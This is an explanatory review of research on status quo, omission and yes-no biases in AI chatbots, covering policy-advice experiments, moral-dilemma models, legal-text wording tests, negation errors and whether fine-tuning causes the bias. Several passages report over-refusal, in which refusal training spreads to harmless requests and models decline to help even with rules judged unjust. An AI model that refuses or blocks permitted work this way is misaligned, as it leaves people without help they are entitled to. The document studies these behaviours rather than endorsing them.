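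ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) includes a controlled experiment on policy. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They presented each scenario as a new initiative and as an existing one, and set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100. Each of the six chatbots received 4,800 prompts, for a total of 28,800. A separate AI model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

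If the question was the same in both conditions, a lean towards "no" cannot explain the gap. Answering "yes" to "Should we proceed?" means that the policy will be in force, whether it is new or old. A lean towards "no" would therefore lower both percentages and leave the difference roughly unchanged. Half of the 36-point gap, 0.18, would then be an estimate of *o* alone.

ScholarPeer's example suggests that the question did change. A political staffer asks whether to introduce a rule pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy, the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the chatbot says to keep it. On this description, saying "no" to both proposals is enough to favour the status quo, as in OMIT. "Proceed" combines "yes" to adopting the policy with "no" to repealing it, and the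 0.18 is the sum of *o* and *n*.

The university's "yes" may therefore be shorthand for the "proceed" category. If the turbine example is typical, the result is not yet evidence against a yes-no bias. The chatbots' replies were also long enough to need sorting, and a bias towards one word may be weaker in a paragraph of advice than in a one-word answer. To test for this bias, the researchers would have to reverse some users' questions, such as by asking whether to leave the turbines running or whether to keep the pause.

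According to ScholarPeer, the study's headline figure means that the odds of advice to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The summary of DeWeerdt's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes this as "7.5 times more likely", but advice to proceed was only about twice as likely, at 70% compared with 34%. Even the odds ratio calculated from those two averages is only about 4.5. The higher figure probably comes from comparing similar scenarios with each other, which usually gives a larger ratio than pooling them all.

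The results for other kinds of advice were mixed. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating, where 21% of recommendations were for heat pumps. Those requests don't include a plan for the chatbot to accept or reject, so the contrast with policy advice fits a lean towards rejecting proposals. It also fits the simpler explanation that the subjects are different. The chatbots did have 4.1 times the odds of suggesting an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this finding tentative. A lean towards "no" can't explain that recommendation, but an owner who already has a charger at home has a good reason to buy another electric car.

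There are also good reasons to favour an existing policy. Repealing it takes effort and may disrupt people who have planned around it, and the fact that someone adopted it is some evidence in its favour. But these reasons may not justify a gap of 36 points, especially since the scenarios were otherwise the same.

### Status quo bias without a "yes" or "no"

A simpler way to rule out an effect of the words "yes" and "no" is to ask a question that isn't answered with either. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) does this by adapting a test that the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people in 1988. The respondent chooses one of four ways to divide a transport safety budget between highways and cars. The researcher varies which of the four is presented as the current allocation.

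When the present split was 60% and 40%, for example, one option was to keep it and another was to move 10% of the budget from the highway program to car safety. Each of 24 simulated respondents answered four versions, with a different allocation as the status quo in each. All the models showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less than the others.

Since none of the options is "no", a lean towards that word can't have produced the result. This makes the result the clearest evidence here that some models do prefer existing arrangements. The wording may still have contributed, because "maintain present budget amounts" sounds milder than an option that begins with "decrease". The test also involves budgets rather than moral dilemmas, so it doesn't show how much of the OMIT score comes from this preference.

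People show a similar preference when they give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample read about a town layout that put cycling and walking ahead of driving. Some participants read that the layout was planned, and others read that it was already in place. Those who read that it was planned rated it lower, and the difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

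### The same problem in research on people

Psychologists who study moral dilemmas have also struggled to isolate a preference for inaction. *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* describes how researchers have interpreted opposition to diverting the trolley as deontological, meaning that it follows a moral rule. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* acknowledges that trolley-type scenarios alone cannot separate rule-following from a preference for inaction.

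Gawronski, Armstrong, Conway and colleagues proposed the CNI model as a solution in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). The model measures sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction over action (*I*). *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, describes a set of 24 dilemmas built for the model. Körner and colleagues later expanded the set to 48.

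The dilemmas vary in two ways, which gives four types. A moral norm either forbids an action, such as killing someone, or demands one, such as stopping someone else from killing, and the benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the harms. In the model, a respondent follows the consequences with probability *C*. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability *N*. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability *I*, where 0.5 is neutral.

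*More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* gives values of 0.120 for *C*, 0.249 for *N* and 0.451 for *I* across a group of people with internet addiction and a comparison group. The table shows the chance of inaction that these values imply for each type of dilemma.

| Moral norm | Benefits of acting | Chance of inaction | With the human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Greater than costs | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.52 |
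| Forbids acting | Smaller than costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.64 |
| Demands acting | Greater than costs | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.30 |
| Demands acting | Smaller than costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.42 |

A researcher who used only the first type, which includes the trolley problem, would find these people almost evenly split. The other types show that they responded to both norms and consequences and leaned slightly towards action when neither determined their answer.

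The model separates inaction from following a rule, but the standard questions ask whether an action is acceptable, so "no" counts as inaction in all four types. A habit of answering "no" would therefore raise *I*, and a habit of answering "yes" would lower it. Like the OMIT score, *I* combines a preference for or against acting with a preference for answering "yes" or "no".

In people, acquiescence may hide a preference for inaction. With the values above, neither consequences nor norms settle the answer in about 66% of cases, and *I* is 0.049 below neutral, so the overall pull is about −0.03, a slight lean towards action. Krosnick's ten-point gap for acquiescence corresponds to an *n* of −0.05. If the same habit affected these answers, *o* would be about +0.02, a very small lean towards inaction. That estimate comes from surveys, not moral dilemmas, so the correction could easily be too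 large or too small. But acquiescence would make a person's preference for inaction look weaker, while a lean towards "no" would make a model's look stronger, so comparing their values of *I* could exaggerate the difference.

Baron and Goodwin (2020) made a more basic criticism of the model in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. They argued that it is a mistake to treat a preference for harmful inaction as a separate process, because that preference is part of the explanation for deontological answers. People often take a rule like "do no harm" to be about harm they actively cause, so someone who follows it will tend to choose inaction. Settling what a preference for inaction consists of would still leave open how much of *I* comes from the answer word.

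Some evidence suggests that *I* reflects more than a fixed habit of saying "no". *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using the model, reports that *I* rises with stress and with perceived negative intentions, and falls with psychopathy. A simple preference for "no" probably wouldn't depend on what people think of someone's intentions, although stress could plausibly affect both how people answer questions and how willing they are to act.

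Researchers could measure the lean towards "no" directly by reversing the questions, but "Is it acceptable to act?" has no simple opposite. Someone who finds either course acceptable can consistently answer "yes" both to that question and to "Is it acceptable not to act?" Asking "Would you act?" and "Would you hold back?" avoids this problem but measures something slightly different, because these questions ask for a decision rather than a judgement. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people are more sensitive to moral norms when they judge an action than when they decide what to do.

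## The same lean in questions that are not moral

A model that answers "no" to a moral dilemma may be cautious about morality, or it may say "no" to many kinds of questions. Factual questions help separate these explanations because deciding whether a contract limits liability requires no moral caution. They also have right answers, so a researcher can work out how often a model should say "yes".

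### Legal texts in five wordings

Braun expected models to agree too readily but found a lean towards "no" instead. He used nine tasks built on legal texts, with 7,595 questions in total. Seven are in English and come from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models. They include deciding whether a sentence defines a term, whether a clause restricts competition and whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The other two, one in German and one in Polish, are about void or unfair contract clauses.

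Five models answered each question in five wordings. In the neutral wording of the definitions task, the models had to say what type of sentence they were shown, choosing "Definition" or "Other". In the yes/no wording, they had to say whether the sentence was defining a term. The other three wordings begin "Do you agree that", "Don't you agree that" and "Do you disagree that". "No" means "Other" in the yes/no and "agree" wordings but "Definition" in the "disagree" wording. Braun acknowledges that "no" is ambiguous after "don't you agree".

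In English, replacing two named options with a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The "agree" wording raised it by 29% to 187%. The table shows the shares calculated from Braun's English counts.

| Model | Second option, neutral | "No", yes/no | "No", "agree" | "No", "don't you agree" | "No", "disagree" (means first option) |
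|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 25% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 51% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 20% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 58% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 53% | 43% |

Acquiescence would add "yes" answers to both the "agree" and the "disagree" questions. A tendency to disagree would add "no" answers to the "agree" questions and "yes" answers to the "disagree" questions. Braun concludes that the models instead favour the word "no", because "no" also rose in the "disagree" wording for four of the five models, by 6% to 292%. For the fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 83%.

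That part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because the percentages compare "no" in the "disagree" wording with the second option in the neutral wording, but "no" to "do you disagree?" means the first option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 86% of the time in the neutral wording. If it were consistent, it would also have said "no" to the "disagree" wording 86% of the time, but it did so 41% of the time. When "no" is compared with the first option instead, it falls in all five models, by 31% to 85%.

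The "agree" and "disagree" questions also form a flip pair, meaning two questions that put the same choice in opposite ways, so they can be compared without using the neutral wording. A consistent model's two "no" shares should add up to 100%. They add up to about 102% for GPT-4o, but only 70% to 80% for the other four models, which therefore leaned towards "yes" on this pair. Each of the four must have said "yes" to both questions for at least a fifth of the texts. All five models rejected the proposed description more often under both the "agree" and "disagree" wordings than under the neutral one. That looks more like the tendency to disagree, which Braun ruled out, than a preference for the word "no".

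The neutral wording is also biased. About half the texts in the two largest English tasks fit the first option, yet three of the models chose it in roughly 80% or more of all their answers to the neutral wording. In the task about caps on liability, Llama-3.1-8B picked "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses and was right half the time. The yes/no wording raised its accuracy to 80%. Some of the extra "no" answers therefore corrected a lean towards the first label, which was also the more specific one when the alternative was "Other".

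Braun's yes/no prompts all end by asking for "Yes" or "No", in that order, so the design can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Huang raises the same problem about moral questions.

German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Switching from the neutral to the yes/no wording changed the number of second-option answers by between −24% and +220% in German and between −29% and +536% in Polish. A lean towards rejecting whatever the question proposes should carry over to other languages better than a lean towards an English word. But the German and Polish tasks covered only void or unfair clauses, so the subject may have affected the results more than the language did.

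### Yes-or-no answers and ratings

Yes-no answers can also be compared with ratings on a scale. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on 210 value statements. Some were moral ("Abortion should be a legal option") and others hardly moral, such as that Thanksgiving should move to another date. The models played survey respondents with given ages, political views and levels of education. They either rated their support from 0 to 10 or answered "yes" for support and "no" for opposition.

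Lu and colleagues counted a rating above the midpoint as support and assigned midpoint ratings at random. The models supported the statements 74.5% of the time when they used the scale and 60.7% of the time when they answered "yes" or "no".

The fall did not depend on the word "no". Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the meanings were swapped. The first prompt listed support last and the second listed it first, so option order can't explain the whole fall either. The rest looks like verdict attachment, a preference for affirming or, in this case, rejecting whatever the prompt proposes.

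Part of the lean may come from dividing the scale at its midpoint, since a respondent who rates a statement 6 out of 10 might reasonably decline to "support" it. But people don't seem to respond this way. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which people were 13% more likely to answer "yes" in a binary format than on a continuous scale.

The second experiment used 213 news headlines and did find an effect of the answer word. The models rated 39.9% of headlines as positive on a six-point scale. When they had to choose between the letters K and L, with the meanings swapped in half the trials, they classified 24.6% as positive. Asked "is this headline positive?", they answered "yes" for 23.2%. Asked "is this headline negative?", they answered "no" for 59.3%.

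The last two questions are a flip pair, and the "no" answers add up to 136%, so *n*, the measure of the pull towards "no" used earlier, is about 0.18. Some of the double "no" answers could be correct, since a dull headline is neither positive nor negative. The letters didn't allow a neutral answer and still produced more negative judgments than the scale, which again suggests a lean towards the negative verdict as well as the word "no". Lu and colleagues found both effects in the headlines using a statistical model. Compared with the letters, the extra "no" answers came mainly from the question about negative headlines. For the value statements, replacing the numbers with "yes" and "no" made no significant difference, so the same five models can show a preference for the word "no" in one task and not in another.

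### A lean that changes direction

Smaller open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, don't lean reliably towards "no". In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 of them, four each from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They used 2,100 questions about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana, or a trolley, basks in the sun, and 2,056 questions that come with a sentence of context, such as whether Chao is helping Yan, given that Chao is making Yan's job easier. "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions in each set.

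The bias score is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. It runs from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to +1. Bhatt and Ivanova compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" and counted the more probable word as its answer, so refusals and long replies don't affect the score.

When the prompt was only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the general knowledge questions, but three of them (MPT, Qwen and OLMo) leaned towards "no" on the questions with context. Adding a one-line instruction and two worked examples changed MPT's slight lean towards "yes" on the general knowledge questions into a lean towards "no". Models in the same family leaned the same way on a given set and prompt, which suggests that something in their shared design or training affects which way they lean.

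The instruction-tuned models were less biased than their untuned counterparts, by an average of 0.04 to 0.17 on the scale, so the tuning did not create a general lean towards "no" in these families.

A fixed preference for one word also isn't enough to explain the results. Subtracting the preference a model has for "yes" or "no" before it sees any question often reversed the bias, while a correction fitted to each set of questions nearly removed it.

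Language models thus also show a yes-no bias on questions that are not moral, though they do not always lean towards "no" on them. The strongest evidence for a lean towards "no" on such questions comes from chat models released in 2024 and early 2025, and it depends on the task and on the comparison a researcher chooses.

### "No" as a substitute for "I don't know"

One explanation for the variation is that models say "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) tested this with four models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of factual questions.

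They first sorted the questions into three groups for each model, according to whether it had correct knowledge, incorrect knowledge or none. The model could answer or say that it didn't know, and for the yes/no sets they kept only questions on which it made the same choice under three orderings of the options.

The researchers then asked each question in two formats. One required "yes" or "no", and the other offered two options that spelled out the answers. For each format, they took accuracy on questions where the negative answer was right and subtracted accuracy on questions where the positive answer was right. The result is positive if a model favours negative answers. Their bias score is half the difference between the results for the two formats, so it measures only how much that lean grows when the model has to answer "yes" or "no".

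When the model lacked knowledge, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set (85.7%). The lean was weaker when the model knew something relevant, even if what it knew was wrong. Model size didn't explain the lean, since GPT-4o had a stronger lean than a much smaller Mistral model.

Allowing the answer "unanswerable" showed that the models had often said "no" when they did not know the answer. On questions where GPT-4o lacked knowledge and "yes" was correct, 62% of its "no" answers changed to "unanswerable", compared with 34% of its "yes" answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 94% and 30%. However, on questions it had the knowledge to answer, Qwen also changed 60% of its correct "no" answers to "unanswerable". Supplying a relevant text also reduced the bias score, while asking the models to reason step by step usually increased it.

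The answer words also contributed to the lean, so ignorance doesn't fully explain it. When Song and colleagues put letters beside "Yes" and "No" and had the model choose a letter, the lean shrank in most cases for three of the four models.

In earlier work with other colleagues, the same three researchers looked for the source of the bias inside the network. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) turned reasoning problems into yes-no questions such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" The models were usually right when they said "yes", but in many cases they failed to say it when they should have.

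The researchers then examined attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. At each token after the instructions, a head gives some weight *a* to the word "Yes" in the instructions and some weight *b* to the word "No". The head's score is the sum of (*a* + *b*) × log(*b*/*a*) over those tokens. The score is high if the head gives a lot of attention to the two answer words, most of it to "No".

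Total scores rose with the models' confidence in "no", with correlations of 0.36 to 0.63 across four open models. Between 74% and 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads were the same from one subject area to another, so these heads attend to "No" largely regardless of the question. Retraining them narrowed the gap between wrong "no" and wrong "yes" answers without reducing overall performance. This doesn't prove that the heads cause the lean, because the right answer to every retraining example was "yes", and such training could offset a lean that started elsewhere.

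A moral dilemma contains no fact for the model to look up, so the same habit might produce a "no" on dilemmas too. If so, the lean should be strongest where the model is least certain. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that double "no" answers were more common on contested dilemmas than on a random sample. But any bias would change more answers when a dilemma is evenly balanced. Song and colleagues also tested only factual questions, and their finding may not extend to dilemmas, because a model can strongly favor one answer even when there is no agreed answer.

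### Overlooking the "not"

The other explanation is that models handle negation badly. A model that reads "they should not rob the store" as "they should rob the store" will answer both the same way, even if it has no bias toward "no".

*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and suggested that training text contains too little negation. Recent models still struggle with it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not" or an equivalent. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. A typical error is to answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain.

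People rarely ask such questions, and a model might take the "not" for a slip, so these rates probably overstate the errors it would make on natural questions. Still, models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this in open models to how they process negation. The "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens that of another city, such as "Paris". If "Madrid" is strongly supported, the weakening may not be enough, and the model still answers "Madrid".

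*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports similar results. Most of the models it tested were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts, and all were significantly worse on negated ones. The "not" still consistently shifted the relative probabilities of the two answers, so a model can process a "not" without changing its answer. The errors came from late-layer attention, which promoted simple shortcuts, and disabling it greatly improved accuracy.

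Two audits asked models about prohibitions directly. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 ethical scenarios and asked whether they agreed that the people involved should, or should not, take some action. The disagreement rates below follow from their results. If a model is consistent, its rates for the "should" and "should not" versions should add up to 100%.

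| Models | Disagree with "should" | Disagree with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese commercial | 69% | 27% | 96% |
| US commercial | 75% | 40% | 115% |
| Small open-source | 71% | 80% | 151% |

Elkins and Chun link the small models' results to a failure to process negation. Their second audit, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), covered 16 models and found that the small open ones disagreed with "should" statements 76% of the time and with "should not" statements 77% of the time, as if the "not" were missing.

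The responses don't seem to mean that the actions were permissible but optional, because only one of 198 hand-coded labels was an explicit judgment that the action was permissible. In 13% of the coded responses, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision, so some contradictions may arise when the model turns its conclusion into "agree" or "disagree" rather than when it processes the question. The coding also showed that counting every "disagree" with a prohibition as support for the action overstates real endorsement by 38%.

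### Errors that tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict the same answers for actions the model opposes and different answers for actions it favours.

| Model's view of the action | Consistent answers to "should" and "should not" | If it overlooks "not" | If it always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | Yes, no | Yes, yes | No, no |
| Against | No, yes | No, no | No, no |

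A model that overlooks "not" can therefore seem to favour "no" only because the researcher chose actions it usually advises against. Let *p* be the chance that it answers "yes" to the plain question and *m* the chance that it overlooks the "not" in the negated one. It answers "no" to the plain question with probability 1 − *p*, and to the negated question with probability (1 − *m*)*p* + *m*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 + *m*(1 − 2*p*). If *m* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.3, the total is 1.2, which looks like a lean towards "no". If *p* is 0.7 instead, the total is 0.8, which looks like a lean towards "yes".

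The small models in the audits mostly opposed the proposed actions, so they could have disagreed with both the plain statements and the prohibitions because they ignored the "not" or because they leaned towards disagreement. In the 23-model audit, ignoring every "not" would have made them disagree with prohibitions 71% of the time, the same as for the plain statements, but they disagreed 80% of the time. Either they also leaned towards disagreement, or they overlooked "not" more often for actions they opposed. The 76% and 77% in the second audit are almost exactly what ignoring every "not" would produce, though a strong lean towards "disagree" could produce the same numbers.

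Braun's figures are more revealing because the models answered differently. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma mostly said "yes" to "do you agree?", so reading "disagree" as "agree" could explain why they often said "yes" to both. Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B mostly said "no" to "do you agree?". The same misreading would have given them extra "no" answers, but they gave extra "yes" answers. Models used to grade other models' writing also make the error of answering "yes" to both a question and its negation, as *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with one such model.

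Misread negation does not explain the original moral finding well, because most of Cheung and colleagues' reworded questions, such as "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", contain no "not". A tendency to answer "no", or to reject whatever is proposed, can still lead a model to answer "no" to both versions of such a question.

A direct test would use actions that a model clearly favours, such as calling an ambulance for an injured stranger, and ask "Should you call?", "Should you not call?" and "Should you leave the stranger without help?" A model that overlooks negation would say "yes" to the first two but correctly say "no" to the third, which describes the opposite course without a "not". A model with a strong enough lean towards "no" would say "no" to all three. The researcher would also need to check that the model knows the relevant facts, since a wrong answer to a negated question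 can come from missing knowledge as well as from the negation, as Kim, Koo and Lim note in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*.

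## Whether fine-tuning and refusal training produce the bias

Missing knowledge and misread negation don't fully explain why chat models say "no" to both sides of a moral dilemma, so Cheung and colleagues also looked for a cause in training. People also prefer inaction, so models could have learned that preference from human writing. The lean towards "no" is harder to explain that way, because people in the same studies showed little of it.

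### Study 4: three versions of Llama 3.1

Study 4 compared the base and chat models of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a third version, Centaur, which isn't an assistant. Centaur's developers wanted a model that could predict how people would behave in new experiments, so they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 10 million responses that people gave in 160 psychology experiments (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*).

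Dolan reports that the chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. The base and chat models share the same pretraining, so the difference must have arisen after pretraining. Centaur's result suggests that whether fine-tuning produces the biases depends on its content. Maximilian Maier told Dolan that, "paradoxically", the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

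The researchers are more careful in print. They write in the abstract that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots, and they refer to "some evidence" in the significance statement. That caution seems about right for a comparison within one model family. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on those models.

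A base model can also look unbiased because it barely responds to the question. One that said "yes" and "no" at random would show neither bias. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and told them to reply with only "yes" or "no". Four open base models complied in 51% to 92% of replies, compared with 94% to 100% for the finished chat versions. Llama's base model would be a more convincing control if it also reliably favoured the same outcome when the wording changed.

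Centaur's result also needs careful interpretation, because people in Studies 1 and 2 preferred inaction to some degree, so a faithful imitation of people should too, though perhaps not strongly. Schröder and colleagues also found that models stop resembling people when a small rewording changes the meaning of a sentence. In one item, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average, well on the immoral side. When "shame" was changed to "shave", the human rating rose to 0.48, while GPT-4's moved only from −3.90 to −3.82. They report that Centaur's answers also differed notably from people's. Its good performance in Study 4 is therefore evidence about these two biases and doesn't show that it generally judges as people do.

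In Lee and colleagues' tests on OMIT, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model gave double "no" answers much less often (11%) than the 8-billion-parameter one (49%). The larger chat model, which is the fairer comparison for Centaur because both have 70 billion parameters, showed hardly any overall lean towards inaction. Study 4 may have found strong biases because it used different dilemmas and prompts. Still, the two chat models come from the same release, and Meta presumably trained them to refuse much the same things. If refusal training causes the bias, how far the effect spreads must depend on something about model size. Larger models may learn more precisely which requests to refuse.

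### Other comparisons of base and chat models

A large study by Binz and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, also found that chat training makes models less like people. This fits Study 4, but a chat model could match people less well for many reasons unrelated to saying "no".

The evidence on yes-no bias itself is mixed. Bhatt and Ivanova tested small open models on factual questions and found that the instruction-tuned versions were less biased than the untuned ones. Parikh cites a study by Tjuatja and colleagues in which preference-trained models were less sensitive than base models to survey questions phrased in terms of agreement. If base models pick up some of the human tendency to agree, fine-tuning may partly remove it, which would reduce "yes" answers without teaching the model anything about refusing.

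Researchers have also swapped instruction-tuning datasets between models to find out where more than 30 other cognitive biases come from. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only the fine-tuning data. A particular bias can be an exception to this pattern, so the result is compatible with Study 4. But it is a reason to check whether a base model already has a weak version of the bias before concluding that fine-tuning created it.

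### The refusal hypothesis

Study 4 compares a model before any chat fine-tuning with the same model after all of it. Instruction tuning, preference training and refusal training all happen in between, so the study can't show which of them is responsible. Refusal training is an obvious suspect, and the argument against it has four steps:

1. Developers show the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them.
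2. The habit spreads to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A dilemma about assisted suicide or stolen financial records shares much of its vocabulary with requests that a model should decline.
3. Refusals often begin with "no" or mean something close to it. Training that makes refusals more likely may therefore make "no" more likely too, especially when the prompt allows only "yes" or "no".
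4. People who rate the model's replies see advice to do nothing as safer than advice to act, so preference training adds a preference for inaction.

The hypothesis combines two causes. A habit of refusing would produce yes-no bias, while cautious raters would produce omission bias and could do so even if the model never saw a refusal.

Raters' caution about acting can't alone explain why a model answers "no" to both questions about the phone call, because that caution would favour answering "yes" when asked about staying on the call.

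Preference training can turn a small preference among raters into a large bias. In the standard idealised version, the log-odds of answering "no" rise by the log-odds that raters prefer "no", divided by a constant, β, that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. If raters choose "no" over "yes" 55% of the time (log-odds of 0.20) and β is 0.1, a common setting, the model's log-odds rise by 2.0. A model that started out evenly split would then answer "no" 88% of the time. Actual training rarely reaches this ideal, and raters usually compare whole replies rather than single words.

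### Refusing to answer and answering "no"

A refusal gives no verdict, but it can be worded much like a "no". About 88% of the replies in Parikh's study were just "yes" or "no". A human coder read a sample of the longer replies and judged 24 of the 47 that opened with "no" to be refusals or versions of "it depends". A program that recorded only the first word would count all 24 as "no". Parikh therefore reports only how often a model agrees and doesn't treat the remaining replies as disagreement.

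Explicit refusals can't fully explain the biases. Some companies' models refused two of Huang's 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary medicine, so Huang analysed those separately. The biases appeared on the other 18. A habit learned from refusals could still affect a model's answers to dilemmas that it doesn't refuse.

Over-refusal might also lead models to defer to rules in moral dilemmas. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Similar deference might explain some of the models' answers, but not their preference for inaction in Study 1, which also appeared when the rule called for acting.

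If models learned to answer "no" from refusing harmful requests, the bias should be strongest on questions that resemble those requests. However, the models in Study 3 leaned towards "no" on Reddit users' everyday conflicts, and Braun found extra "no" answers to yes-or-no questions about legal texts, which give a model nothing to refuse. The habit might have spread to these questions too, but then resemblance to harmful requests would explain little of the bias.

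Chat models don't say "no" to everything, either. When Parikh asked 106 models questions such as "Should I go with Luna?" about each of two options, they said "yes" 71% of the time on average. Saying "yes" to both options is reasonable when either would do, but a model with a strong general tendency to answer "no" should say "yes" less often than this.

### Evidence from successive stages of training

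A better way to find the source of a bias is to test a model after each stage of its training. Parikh did this with four open models, though the study was about how a user's phrasing affects agreement, not about moral dilemmas.

The table gives two measures in percentage points. The first is how much more often a model agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with "Luna is the better choice, right?" The second is how much its agreement rose when the user first stated a preference, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training.

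| Model | Measure | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | "Maybe?" minus "right?" | −3 | +7 | +18 | +13 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Announced preference | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | "Maybe?" minus "right?" | +5 | +10 | +7 | +10 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Announced preference | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Tulu 3 8B | "Maybe?" minus "right?" | −4 | +13 | +30 | +22 |
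| Tulu 3 8B | Announced preference | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | "Maybe?" minus "right?" | 0 | not tested | not tested | +28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Announced preference | +17 | not tested | not tested | +31 |

None of the base models clearly distinguished "maybe?" from "right?", but all four finished models did. The three that Parikh tested after instruction tuning already showed the difference before any preference training. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model sensitive to wording in a way that its base model isn't. It can also amplify an existing sensitivity, as when OLMo 3.1's response to an announced preference more than doubled during DPO.

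These figures don't directly measure a lean towards "no", because Parikh compares differently worded versions of the same question, so a constant preference for either word cancels out. Some of the change between the base models and later stages could also come from the prompts, because Parikh gave the base models plain text ending in "Answer:" and the others a normal chat message.

The design could still test the refusal hypothesis if researchers used flip pairs instead. They could fine-tune copies of one base model on the same data, adding examples of refusals for only some copies, and then ask each copy both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" If refusal training is responsible, the copies trained on refusals should answer "no" more often than the others on each question. Cheung and colleagues did not run this comparison, and neither did Huang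 or Parikh.

Another test would be to find the internal activity that distinguishes requests a model declines from those it accepts, strengthen it slightly while the model answers harmless flip pairs, and see whether "no" becomes more common on both questions in a pair. Researchers could start with the attention heads that Yu and colleagues found to favour the word "No" across subjects. If those heads are also active when the model declines a request, the case for a shared cause would be stronger.

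### Sharpening and answer formats

Fine-tuning could also reveal a bias that the base model already had. Huang's formula helps to show how. It gives the probability that a model chooses a particular course as 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*t* ± *w*)/*s*)), where *t* is the model's stance and *w* is the push from the form of the question, added when it favours the course and subtracted when it doesn't. The value *s* measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. A model with a small *s* nearly always gives the same answer unless *t* ± *w* is close to zero.

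Suppose a base model has no preference either way, so *t* is 0, and that *w* is 0.1 and *s* is 1. It chooses the course 52.5% of the time when the question's form favours it and 47.5% when it doesn't, a gap of 5 points that a small study could easily miss. If fine-tuning reduces *s* to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the rates become 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. Study 4 would then find a bias only in the chat model, even though the push, *w*, is the same in both.

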